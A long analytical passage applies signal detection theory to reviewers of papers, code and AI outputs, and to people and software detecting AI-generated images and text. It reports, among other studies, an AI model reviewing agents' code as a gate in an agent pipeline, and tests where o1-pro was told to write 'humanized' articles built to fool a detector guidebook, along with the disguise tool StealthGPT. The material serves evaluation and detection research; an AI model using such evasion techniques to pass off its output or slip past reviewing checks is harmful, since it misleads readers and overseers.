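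The trial mainly tested reviewer training. One group attended a one-day workshop, another worked through a self-taught package and a third had no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the self-taught group reported an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, has since examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

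Even the short-lived gain may have come from harsher reviewing rather than greater sensitivity. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. All three papers deserved rejection, and the researchers counted only the planted errors that reviewers reported, so a course that only made reviewers harsher could have produced the same results. To tell the difference, the BMJ would have had to include a sound paper and count the unfounded criticisms of it.

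### AI reviewers and the missing false alarms

Researchers now use the same method on AI systems that review papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to nine versions of general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. An AI judge then matched the systems' comments with the planted errors. The table gives six of the eleven results.

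| System | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

GPT-5.5's hit rate of 71% and the BMJ reviewers' 29% aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different papers and different errors. The system also wrote about 51 comments on each paper, whereas Greenhalgh listed three flaws.

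Most of GPT-5.5's comments matched no planted error. The original papers presumably had flaws of their own, and Litvak did not check whether the unmatched comments were right, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Without it, we can't rank the systems by sensitivity or say how strongly the lack of a comment suggests that a passage is sound. Suppose GPT-5.5 also flagged 30% of comparable sound passages and Reviewer3 flagged only 2%. Then d′ would be 1.08 for GPT-5.5 and 1.53 for Reviewer3, so Reviewer3 would be better at telling flawed passages from sound ones, despite being at the bottom of the table.

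Together, the eleven systems caught 93 of the errors. Running the same model three times had found no extra errors, so the gain came from combining systems that miss different errors. But the systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, and someone would have to work out which are duplicates and which are wrong.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions, along with the details of preregistration (publicly recording a study's plan in advance). A careful reviewer would have asked about these, because without them a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

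An AI reviewer that was quicker to say something was missing might have caught some of the seven, but it would probably also have raised more false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The third most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they said something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, although the paper gave the correction in an equation.

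Including controls with no planted errors makes it possible to measure this trade-off. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, describes a team of AI agents that analyse X-ray observations and write their own analysis software. Each new piece of software must pass automatic checks and then a review by another AI model. To test this process, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the software, such as invented values and a confusion between degrees and radians, and also submitted 69 control changes with no planted defect. The automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects and none of the controls. The reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 46 of the remaining 47 defects, but also 40 of the 69 controls.

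Zhou tested eight models as reviewers. Each caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most controls, so their higher detection rate comes at least partly from a lower threshold for rejecting code.

The model that catches the most defects is not necessarily the most sensitive. Under the log-linear correction, GPT-5.6 Sol has a d′ of about 1.7, while a model that caught only 31 of the 47 defects but rejected no controls would have a d′ of about 2.9. But an approval from GPT-5.6 Sol would be stronger evidence that code is sound. It passed 1 of the 47 defective changes and 29 of 69 controls, for a likelihood ratio of 0.05, compared with 0.34 for the hypothetical model. Zhou chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it caught the most defects, and accepted that each false rejection would use up one of the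 agents' five attempts to submit a tool.

GPT-5.6 Sol is probably also better at telling defective code from sound code than its d′ suggests. If it had rejected defective changes only as often as it rejected the controls, it would have rejected about 27 of the 47. But 44 of its 46 correct rejections named the planted defect, according to an AI model that read its reasons. Most of the GPT models' objections to the controls pointed to real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so some of these false alarms correctly identified flaws that Zhou hadn't planted.

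### Not seeing and not looking

Someone can miss a flaw by examining it and judging it to be fine, or by never looking at it. In visual search, researchers can use eye tracking to distinguish the two. In an experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched screens of 24 similar shapes for a T or an O, which were usually absent. Under ordinary conditions, they missed 32% of the targets. They missed 18% without ever looking at the target, and missed another 14% because they looked at it but still answered that there was none.

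A reviewer of a scientific paper can leave much more unexamined. About three-quarters of the papers in Kim and colleagues' study came with code, which the AI reviewers could access. For a paper on using neural networks to compute wavefunctions, GPT-5.2 compared the code with the equations in the text and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of a formula the researchers had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The expert who judged the criticism was impressed. Inspecting code takes too long, and the expert admitted, "I am not doing it on a regular basis."

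A reviewer who never opens the code has a d′ of 0 for flaws visible only there, like the rater in the first section who never looked up references. This is true even if ten minutes with the files would have been enough to find most of the flaws. Such a reviewer needs more time or an instruction to open the files, and a course on spotting programming errors wouldn't help. A reviewer who reads the code but misses the flaws needs that course or a better tool. Testers could tell these cases apart by planting one glaring error in the code along with the subtle ones. A competent programmer who misses the glaring error probably never opened the file.

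Automatic checks have the same weakness. Zhou planted four of the calculation errors twice, once with a test that ran the faulty calculation in a way that exposed the error and once with a test that didn't. The checks stopped all four errors with the first kind of test and none with the second.

Kim and colleagues planted no errors, so their study can't give a hit rate, but it suggests how much each reviewer leaves out. Only 26% of the criticisms in one human review had a counterpart in another human review of the same paper, and only 44% were about a part of the paper that the other review also criticized. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the experts judged 82% of those correct. The human reviewers may have noticed some of these problems and thought them too minor to mention. The experts rated 58% of the criticisms that only AI reviewers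 made as highly significant, compared with 64% of those that human reviewers also made.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A hit rate for planted errors is only as useful as the errors are realistic. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of the errors, and Litvak needed several rounds of changes, including deleting key passages, to make the test hard enough. So the 71% partly reflects when Litvak stopped adjusting the difficulty. Litvak also spread the errors evenly over different categories. Nobody knows how common each category is in real papers, so the systems might be worst at the errors that scientists make most often.

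Litvak considers correcting for this by counting the natural errors of each type that the systems find and dividing by the hit rate for planted errors of that type. For example, if systems catch a tenth of the planted errors of some type, there should be ten times as many natural errors of that type as they report. The method fails for omissions that no system catches, because the hit rate is zero. It would also need a false-alarm rate, since some of what the systems report won't be errors.

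Planted flaws can also be too easy for a particular reviewer. Zhou took 11 of the 65 defects from objections that the AI code reviewer had raised in earlier work, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11. Its score hardly changes without them (35 out of 36), but a test made entirely of such defects would contain only the kinds of flaws the reviewer was already known to notice. The same caution applies when developers insert bugs into code to train and test AI critics.

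In the BMJ trial, the papers were much worse than those the journal normally sent out, and the reviewers knew they were in a study. Some searched the literature and found the original articles. Schroter and colleagues report that some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others realised somebody had tampered with them and looked harder for errors.

### When flaws are rare

Planting errors also raises their base rate, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images had one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are even rarer in breast cancer screening, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America,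 according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Experience does not prevent the effect, which studies cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

A rater's hit rate on a test where half the outputs are flawed may therefore overstate the share of flaws they would catch in everyday work. The size of the gap depends on whether rare flaws lower raters' sensitivity or only make them more reluctant to flag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People's threshold for reporting a target was much higher when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.8 (the difference divided by the spread between people). The corresponding difference in sensitivity was 0.13, with a 95% interval from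 −0.11 to 0.37.

If the same holds for raters of AI outputs, d′ from a balanced test should carry over to everyday work much better than the hit rate does. A rater who flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones on that test has a d′ of 1.68 and a threshold, c, of 0. If c rises to 1 when flaws become rare, the same rater will flag 44% of flawed outputs and 3% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio for a clean verdict then rises from 0.25 to 0.58, although the rater's ability hasn't changed. A balanced test is thus reasonable for estimating d′, but the tester has to measure c at something like the real base rate.

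The evidence that sensitivity stays the same isn't conclusive. The interval is consistent with a modest loss. A higher threshold can also raise d′ when the two curves differ in width, which could hide a real drop in sensitivity. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies reported larger threshold shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most missed targets to lapses of attention, which cause misses however low the threshold is.

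It is also unclear how well results from visual search apply to people who read AI outputs. The threshold shift was larger in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because people who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing come to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI outputs often never learn whether they were right. In some experiments where people sorted items one at a time without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count milder cases as examples of the rare category.

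### Planting threats in luggage

Airport security services in many countries plant targets during live work. Their system, threat image projection, inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that the threat was artificial. The projected images continuously measure each screener's hit rate, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

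Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. In their first experiment, people looked for a T among L shapes on 250 screens, 10% of which had a T. Adding 50 screens that all had a T, each followed by feedback, helped people find more of the Ts on the original 250. The added screens raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that making targets seem more common helped more than the feedback did.

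The benefit was limited to the kind of target that the experimenters planted. When people had to look for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In the eye-tracking experiment, 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, and people's first dozen or so glances at a screen favoured shapes that resembled it. A team that plants only arithmetic slips in AI outputs might likewise teach its reviewers to check the arithmetic first.

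Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets improve sensitivity, because hits rose without a detectable rise in false alarms. That conclusion is hard to establish when false alarms are so rare. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%. If the false-alarm rate started at 1%, a lower threshold for reporting a target could have produced the same gain in hits while raising false alarms only to about 1.8%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and they also raised false alarms.

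These results mean that planting flaws to measure a hit rate also raises that rate. A screener who catches 80% of projected guns might catch fewer real ones if the projections stopped.

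## AI-generated images that people take for photographs

As AI-generated images have improved, people have become worse at recognising them. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. The raters are the same kind of people in both cases, so the decline should reflect a difference in the images. They were judging where a picture came from, not whether it had a flaw, so a hit means calling an AI image AI-generated, and a false alarm means calling a real photograph AI-generated.

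### When a 54% hit rate is close to chance

Das describes both figures as the share of AI-generated images that people identify, so they are hit rates. A hit rate of 54% is "close to chance", as the title puts it, only if the same people also call about half of real photographs AI-generated. If they call only 20% of real photographs AI-generated, they can tell the two apart fairly well. The percentages would mean something different if they were overall accuracy, or if people had chosen between an AI image and a photograph shown side by side. The table gives the d′ for each reading.

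| What the percentages measure | d′ for early Midjourney (71%) | d′ for models since 2025 (54%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, with false alarms on 20% of photographs | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| Hits, with false alarms on 50% of photographs | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Overall accuracy on an even mix, no bias | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| Choices between an AI image and a photograph | 0.78 | 0.14 |

So 54% could come from people who can barely tell the difference or from people slightly better at it than raters A and B in the first section, who had a d′ of 0.84.

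The percentage of people who correctly identify a real photograph can be misleading on its own. In *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, a report by the survey company Conjointly, 71% of the people who saw a real classroom correctly called it real, but only 35% identified an AI-generated classroom as AI. Most people called each picture real, so d′ for the pair is only 0.17. Over all the pictures, respondents correctly identified 51% of the photographs and 48% of the AI images, for a d′ of about zero.

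The *decline* in Das's figures can be easier to interpret than either figure alone. If people judge old and new AI images mixed together with one set of photographs, they have a single false-alarm rate. It cancels out when we subtract one d′ from the other, which is why the first two rows of the table have the same gap:

z(0.71) − z(0.54) = 0.45

This doesn't work if the two figures come from separate surveys, since people may have become more or less willing to call an image AI-generated in between. If the false alarm rate were 40% in the earlier survey and 24% in the later one, d′ would be 0.81 in both, and the whole decline in hits would come from a higher threshold for giving that answer.

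Other surveys suggest that sensitivity has fallen. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) asked 104 people to classify 25 photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The AI images came from five models, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports that people detected far fewer of the images from the more advanced models. The same photographs were the comparison for all five models, so a change in threshold can't explain the difference. Between June 2023 and October 2024, accuracy in Conjointly's surveys fell on both photographs and AI images, whereas a change in threshold would have raised one and lowered the other.

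### What the images lost

The simplest explanation is that newer images lack the cues ordinary viewers rely on. In CBS News's *Can you spot an AI image?* (July 2026), an expert said that signs such as distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared. Viewers don't seem to have noticed that they are getting worse at telling AI images from real ones. In Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, 42% of the 301 US adults surveyed in September 2025 felt confident or extremely confident that they could do so, up from 31% in June 2023.

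But viewers still do well on some recent images. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people judged real portraits alongside portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. They correctly identified 85.7% of the photographs and 84.7% of the AI portraits (d′ = 2.09). Even for the ChatGPT-4o portraits, which were harder, they identified 80%. From a checklist of cues, 69% of these viewers chose a painting-like look and 65% chose texture, but only 43% chose the eyes.

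Portraits may be easier to detect than other pictures, or these particular portraits may have been easy. Researchers can also make any model look undetectable by selecting its most convincing images. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found an overall success rate of 62% across about 287,000 judgments by over 12,500 players of an online game. Results from about 50% to 85% therefore don't necessarily contradict one another, and a different selection of images from the models released since 2025 could give a figure far from 54%.

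### Training intelligence analysts

Viewers might mistake AI-generated images for photographs because the images contain no visible signs of their origin, or because viewers don't know where to look. Training viewers can help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't change the images. If viewers become better at telling AI images from photographs after training, they must have been missing visible signs before.

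Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested this on 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute slide presentation and then judged another 40. They could zoom in and take as long as they liked over each image. The pool contained 50 AI images and 47 photographs, nearly all in matched pairs of a photograph and an AI image of a similar scene.

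The researchers split the pool into two sets, A and B. One randomly chosen group of analysts judged set A before the training and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. This lets a tester compare results on the same images with and without training, which removes the risk that the second batch was easier.

The slides covered five kinds of giveaway: impossible anatomy, an artificial style such as plastic-looking skin, objects that could not work, violations of physics, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense. They contained 50 AI images but only seven photographs. The photographs also had oddities, such as compression marks, to teach the analysts that an oddity doesn't prove an image is AI-generated.

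That imbalance could have distorted the results. People who have just seen 50 fakes and seven photographs may come to expect fakes, and catch more AI images only because they label more images of both kinds as AI-generated. Earlier training courses gave reason for this concern. Kamali and colleagues describe one by Chen and colleagues that raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

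Kamali and colleagues calculated sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) separately. After the training, d′ was 0.36 higher (p = 0.003), which is strong evidence that the analysts had become better at telling AI images from photographs. Their threshold, c, fell by 0.12, so they called images AI-generated slightly more readily. This change was not significant (p = 0.230), but the threshold may still have changed. If the p-value comes from a standard t-test, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.32 to 0.08.

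The share of images that the analysts judged correctly, worked out from the rounded regression results in the paper, shows where the improvement came from:

| Images | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Photographs, set B | 61% | 63% |
| AI images, set A | 78% | 87% |
| AI images, set B | 77% | 84% |

On average, the hit rate rose from about 78% to 86%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 36% to 33%. A lower threshold alone could have produced the same rise in hits, but it would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 48%.

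Kamali and colleagues instead report that training raised overall accuracy by 9 points, and that most of the gain came from photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points. But the 14 points are the difference between a 10-point improvement in the group that judged set B first and a 4-point decline in the group that judged set A first. Both groups had the training, so subtracting one change from the other removes the average effect of training and mostly leaves the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Comparing results on the same images gives a gain of about 3 points on photographs, 8 on AI images and 5 or 6 overall. The largest effect in the paper, a 40-point gain on portraits, has the same problem. The change in d′ isn't affected, because the researchers averaged over both groups to calculate it.

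The smaller gain still means the images contained cues the analysts had been missing. Accuracy rose on 65 of the 97 images, so a few easy images can't account for the gain. The analysts' comments also changed. Before the training, analysts tended to mention a body part or a vague impression, such as "fingers" or "something looks off". Afterwards, one wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Mentions of anatomy fell from 58% of comments to 44%, while mentions of objects that made no sense rose from 30% to 39%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because many analysts left no comments after the training.

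The experiment doesn't show whether the newest images still have such cues, because its test images came from the Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly models of 2024. The analysts also started at 72% correct, about the same as members of the public who had judged a larger pool of the same images, so they were never close to chance. Nobody retested them weeks later to see whether they remembered the lesson.

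Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reports that researchers at the Australian National University taught people six characteristics of AI-generated faces, and that some of those people reached "near-perfect accuracy". The result in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* implies that those portraits differ from photographs in some way that the young adults weren't fully using. The models might be using pixel patterns that no person could learn to see, though, so their success doesn't guarantee that training would help people.

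A training course that failed would be weaker evidence than one that succeeded, because the failure could mean either that the images had no cues left or only that the training was bad. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which written checklists of cues, without example images or feedback, made no significant difference to people's ability to spot fake faces. A tester who relied on that result alone might have wrongly concluded that the faces had no visible cues.

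### Scoring below chance

People sometimes do slightly worse than they would by guessing. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published experiments on faces from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, an earlier type of image generator. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to produce faces and the other to tell them from real ones. *What you see is not what you get anymore* recounts that 315 people classified a mix of these faces and real ones with 48.2% accuracy. Another 219 people, who first saw training material about flaws in AI images, got 59% right. If neither group was biased towards one answer, d′ was about −0.09 for the first group and 0.46 for the second.

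A negative d′ means that people flag real faces as AI more often than they flag AI faces. Suppose viewers say "human" to 60% of AI faces and only 50% of real ones. They then flag 40% of AI faces (the hit rate) and 50% of real ones (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of −0.25. In signal detection terms, the two curves have changed places, and AI faces arouse less suspicion than real ones. Viewers who noticed no difference would say "human" equally often to both, so these viewers do register a difference but misread it. If they reversed every answer, their d′ would be +0.25.

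In 2023, Elizabeth Miller and colleagues found this pattern for GAN faces and called it AI hyperrealism. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) summarises their explanation. People perceive AI faces as more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and they take these qualities as signs of a real person even though they are more typical of AI faces. The effect may not extend to other media. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* mentions a study in which people rated AI-generated and real voices as equally realistic.

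Viewers who notice that a face is unusually average but misread that cue could quickly become more accurate if told that such faces are more likely to be AI-generated. This advice wouldn't help viewers who see no difference between the faces.

A score under 50% on AI images alone doesn't show that people are misreading a cue. For example, more people identified Conjointly's AI-generated classroom as AI (35%) than thought the real one was AI-generated (29%).

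Misread cues also make chance-level results harder to interpret. If half the viewers take smooth skin as a sign of AI and the other half take it as a sign of a professional photograph, their answers can cancel out and give a group d′ of zero, even though everyone noticed the skin. To rule this out, a researcher would need to calculate d′ for each person over enough images to distinguish consistent misreading from bad luck. An average of 54% could likewise come from a mix of viewers who are good at the task and viewers who are consistently wrong.

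### Realistic pictures of things that never happened

Ordinary viewers are the final authority on whether a picture looks like a photograph to them, but the same picture may fail a stricter standard, such as looking real to a trained analyst. Some of the cues that analysts learn are also flaws. For example, a floating chair seat is a mistake in a picture of an ordinary room, so viewers who overlook it have missed a flaw. Other cues, such as an unusually average face, may reveal that an image is AI-generated without being flaws.

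A realistic picture can also depict something false. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster looking badly damaged. Kamali and colleagues recount that Network Rail, which runs the country's railway infrastructure, stopped trains for safety inspections, delaying 32 services. The image was realistic enough to be worth checking, and inspectors established that it was false by examining the bridge.

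Elections are another opportunity for this kind of deception. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran disinformation tests on six image generators for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute. They found only one company had made real safety improvements since the spring.

Even perfect detection of AI images would not stop people from being misled by real photographs with false captions. A viewer who could spot every AI image would have recognised the picture of the Carlisle Bridge as a fake, but could still have been fooled by an old photograph of another damaged bridge posted with the same caption.

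## AI-written text that most readers miss and some readers catch

Half an hour of training made intelligence analysts better at spotting AI images, but some people can already spot AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave the same articles to people who often write with AI and people who seldom or never do. Because the articles were identical, any difference between the two groups' scores must come from the readers. As with the images, hits and false alarms measure whether people judged authorship correctly, not whether they found flaws.

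### The same articles, two kinds of reader

The study used 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these articles, a language model wrote one of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The readers were freelancers who saw the articles in random order and didn't know about the pairing. They labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision, but weren't told whether they were right.

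Nine people read the first batch, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four of them didn't use language models at all, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 52.5% of the human ones, for a d′ of 0.11. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4 if we treat their judgments as independent. The other five regularly used language models for writing and editing. They flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 3.3% of the human ones, for a d′ of 3.3. (The paper's summary table has slightly different false-alarm rates, 51.7% and 4.0%, but using them changes neither d′ by more than 0.1.)

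The least accurate of the five frequent users got 54 of the 60 articles right, and someone guessing would do that well about once in 20 billion attempts. Nine people are too few to show how common the skill is, or whether writing with AI produces it. People who already have a good ear for prose may be more likely to take editing work that involves AI. But one reliable reader is enough to show that the two kinds of article differ, so the four readers in the first group missed differences that were there. Anyone who had tested only those four might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o's articles were indistinguishable from journalism.

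Those four readers noticed features of the text but often misread them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They expected humans to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true. They also attributed anything in a neutral tone to AI, so they often mistook human writing for AI. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39.

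### Disguising the articles

Only the five frequent users, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, read the other four batches. The researchers took the majority vote as the group's answer.

| AI articles in the batch | Caught by majority vote | Lowest individual hit rate | Highest individual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 of 30 | 87% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 of 30 | 80% | 100% |
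| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 30 of 30 | 87% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 29 of 30 | 17% | 100% |
| o1-pro, "humanized" | 30 of 30 | 0% | 100% |

The experts' majority vote got one of the 300 articles wrong and never flagged a human article as AI-written. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write articles that would fool a detector following the guidebook. The experts were less confident about these articles, but as a group they still caught every one.

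One expert caught 26 of the 30 AI articles in the first batch, but in the last two batches caught only 5 of the plain o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones. With the log-linear correction, d′ fell from about 2.5 to 1.2 and then to −0.5, though the last estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. How well a reader detects one model's writing may therefore be a poor guide to how well they detect another's.

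The experts' majority vote remained accurate because they relied on different clues. One noticed the names the models gave people in their articles (63% of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah). Another paid attention to whether quotations sounded natural, and a third to how the article flowed. Voting would have done little to help the four weaker readers. If five independent readers flagged articles as AI-written at those four readers' average rates, a majority vote would flag 62% of AI articles and 55% of human ones.

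The experts raised no false alarms on 150 human articles, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%. The human articles were also all professionally edited American journalism, so the experts might wrongly flag student essays or work by people writing in a second language more often.

### Software as a second reader

Automatic detectors can also show whether a text contains signs of its origin. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, including news, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. On medium-length and long passages, a commercial detector called Pangram almost never mistook AI text for human text or human text for AI text. It also did well on passages of under 50 words and on text that had gone through StealthGPT, a tool for disguising AI writing. The other detectors were less reliable on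 both.

A detector scores each passage, and its user chooses the threshold for calling a passage AI-written. Jabarian and Imas therefore set a limit on false alarms and compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. Only Pangram could meet a 0.5% limit without losing much of its ability to detect AI text.

When a detector misses AI-written text, that is much weaker evidence about whether the text differs from human writing than when it catches it. In Russell and colleagues' study, an open-source detector called Binoculars caught all 30 of the plain GPT-4o articles but only 2 of the 30 humanized o1-pro articles. Anyone relying on Binoculars alone might have concluded that humanizing had removed the differences, although the five experts could still see them.

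General-purpose language models can now detect AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and asked who had written it. The models had no web access or examples of anyone's writing. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, whose maker employs one of the paper's authors, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts.

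Desai and colleagues also tested models released over two years on the same sample of 860 documents, and newer models were better at judging who wrote the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in late 2026. The high scores are probably not due to models memorising the test documents, because they did almost as well on stories that appeared after their training data ended.

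The best models can also tell far more from a text than whether a human wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company behind 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fable 5.2 named the individual reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Most readers clearly miss a great deal of information about who wrote a text.

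Some AI text remains hard to detect. Fable 5.2's accuracy on prose dropped to 81% when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the text. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that social media posts are much harder to detect when they come from an unreleased model that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of the desired writing.

### Missing the signs or assuming a human wrote it

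In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 67% of human posts but only 43% of posts that an AI model had altered, which looks worse than guessing. In Yan, Jin and colleagues' *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked on tasks in a group chat and then judged whether each of their two teammates was human or AI. They identified only 32% of the AI teammates.

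Both studies let people answer that they didn't know. The table leaves out those answers and compares the results with the first batch in Russell and colleagues' study.

| Readers | AI flagged as AI | Human flagged as AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of LinkedIn posts | 50% | 25% | 0.68 | +0.34 |
| Chat teammates | 38% | 33% | 0.12 | +0.37 |
| People who rarely or never write with AI | 57% | 53% | 0.11 | −0.12 |
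| People who often write with AI | 93% | 3% | 3.29 | +0.19 |

The LinkedIn readers and the chat teammates were about equally reluctant to say "AI", but reluctance explains much more of the LinkedIn result. With a threshold halfway between the two curves, the LinkedIn readers would have caught 63% of the altered posts and wrongly flagged 37% of the human ones. The chat teammates would have flagged about 52% of the AI teammates and 48% of the humans, so they failed almost entirely because they could barely tell the two apart.

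Yan and colleagues describe the chat teammates' bias towards "human" as slight. They measured it with β, an older index of bias that equals e raised to the power c × d′. When d′ is close to zero, β is close to its neutral value of 1, almost regardless of how strongly people are biased.

They also report that there was no skilled minority, since individual d′ scores clustered around zero. But each person made only two judgments, far too few to identify a skilled reader. Better evidence is that people's scores on a test of AI literacy had almost no relation to their sensitivity, although sensitivity scores this noisy would hide a modest relation. The chats did contain signs that readers could have used, because a statistical model could classify the teammates accurately from their language and response times.

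In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people likewise did not reliably distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. But people who described themselves as more expert tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35.

### Political posts

A study in *PNAS* tested 1,122 people on social media posts about the 2024 US presidential debate. According to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), participants correctly identified the AI posts in 58.6% of comparisons. They did better on posts from TikTok than on posts from X. If each comparison paired an AI post with a human one, the formula for choices between two outputs gives a d′ of 0.31. Reluctance to say "AI" doesn't affect such choices, so their errors would be due almost entirely to a lack of sensitivity.

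The participants tended to think that people had written the negative posts and AI the positive ones. This belief about a cue affects d′ rather than c. Someone who always attributed the more cheerful post to AI would be right only when the AI post was in fact more cheerful. A propagandist could exploit that habit by asking a model for angrier posts.

Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, objected that the "human" posts may not all have been human. The researchers screened out automated accounts with Botometer, a tool he considers unreliable, and a real person might also have used AI to write a post. Mislabelled posts would make people look worse at spotting AI text than they are, but probably not by much. If AI had written a fifth of the supposedly human posts, people could only have guessed on those comparisons, and their accuracy on the genuine ones would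 be about 61%.

### A signal detection analysis of the Turing test

A machine passes a Turing test if a human judge can't tell its answers from a person's. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a failure of encoding if the answers contain no usable sign of who wrote them, and a failure of readout if the judge doesn't use signs that are there.

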